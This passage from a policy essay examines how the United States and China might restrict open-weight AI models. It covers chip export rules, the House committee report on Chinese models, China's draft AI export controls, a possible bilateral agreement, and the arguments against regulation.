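No such order can switch off a published model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to restrict remote access to American chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it would give companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors. That is enough to run Kimi K3 but far less than the 3,800 newer processors Mistral used for Large 4. The rule therefore limits the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

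The record of chip controls is disputed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive models. An essay in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening. An article in Just Security argues that they may buy time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, though there is no way to know. If a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish model weights, the controls may also have made them more willing to do so.

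Government testing has limits too. CAISI has evaluated leading Chinese open models, and found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to the National Law Review. These evaluations give American officials useful information, and they don't require the developer's help because anyone can test a published model. But they happen after release, so they can't delay it, and the United States has no authority to make a company in China submit a model beforehand.

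### The House chairs' report

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They recommended banning these models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A federal order had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

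The chairs worried about both dependence and misuse. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. AI models could be harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

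The proposed bans address the worry about dependence. A federal agency that doesn't use a Chinese model won't suffer if the model has hidden flaws or its developer changes the licence. But the bans would not have protected the Korean banks, since the attacker didn't need the banks or the American government to use DeepSeek. The national open-weight initiative would not lower the capability of the best open model either, and might raise it if the initiative overtook Moonshot.

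Companies may respond before Congress acts. Cursor, which makes coding software, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

### China's balance between openness and control

The Chinese government could reduce the capability of the best open model with a single decision, and it has started to create the legal means to do so. On 16 October, its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November but required companies to register covered exports immediately. It exempts technology that is already public, so the rules could not apply to models like Kimi K3.

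The draft would prohibit the export of AI that generates sophisticated malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and of models trained on the most sensitive category of Chinese data. Other advanced models would need an export licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report a ministry spokesperson's assurance that developers who publish such models as open source would receive licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. Foreigners could use the models through hosted services without a licence.

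Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, concludes that the government mainly wants to monitor open releases, not obstruct them. Automatic licences for technology have no established procedure, but those for imported goods usually take ten working days. Colville adds that the ministries could later use the same system to delay or block the best open models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and had the right to publish and license models abroad.

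Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship without publishing the weights. The month before, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The draft could also encourage open releases for a while because, as ChinaTalk points out, a company has a reason to publish a large model before the rules become final.

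The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the scope of the controls was still unsettled by 20 November. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could push the government towards control. He thinks fear of dissidents is less likely to do so, because the state already watches its internet closely. So a Chinese restriction would depend mainly on harm to China. The government might permit a model that endangers hospitals abroad, or block one that benefits the rest of the world, because its decision also has externalities.

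### An agreement between the United States and China

If both governments restrained their developers, neither would have to worry that the other's companies would publish anyway. This would solve the problem that developers X and Y faced in the earlier example. The Chinese ministry's spokesperson said in October that China wanted dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

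An agreement on publication would be easier to verify than one on training, because a government can hide a training run but a developer can't publish a model for everyone without the other side noticing. Detecting a breach would not undo it, so the penalty would have to be severe and credible enough to deter a release in advance. It would not deter a thief who posted the files anonymously. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral, could also still publish, so the two countries would need either to bring those companies' governments into the agreement or to accept the level of openly available capability those companies set.

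### The case against restriction

A regulator also makes mistakes. In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, at least one publishes a model worth −1 in 58% of cases, and at least one publishes a model worth +1 in almost all cases. A single regulator whose judgment is as good as one developer's approves 16% of the harmful models and blocks 16% of the good ones. With these numbers, the regulator makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 27% of the models are harmful. A better-informed regulator would make fewer mistakes, and a catastrophic harm would justify more caution.

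Political pressure can make the mistakes worse. The legal scholar Rozenshtein criticises the June order to Anthropic as an export letter without a standard, based on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Restrictions can also protect established companies. A start-up may be unable to afford a $5 million test that is a minor expense for Amazon. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders used open-weight models to power their products. A ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access. Exempting less capable models helps, but a fixed capability threshold affects more companies over time, because smaller developers eventually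 match what only the leaders can do now.

The Atlantic Council wants regulators to punish harmful conduct instead of restricting code, and the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is a greater risk than open models. Punishment works against criminals the police can find, but like liability, it offers little protection from a rare disaster or an attacker in a country that won't cooperate.

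A rule that only careful developers obey may make the available models less safe. Suppose a careful developer would publish a thoroughly tested model that scores 100 on capability, with some dangerous material filtered from its training data. A careless developer publishes a model that scores 98 without these precautions. If a voluntary standard persuades only the careful developer to hold back, the top score available falls by two points, and everyone who wants the best open model downloads the careless developer's model.
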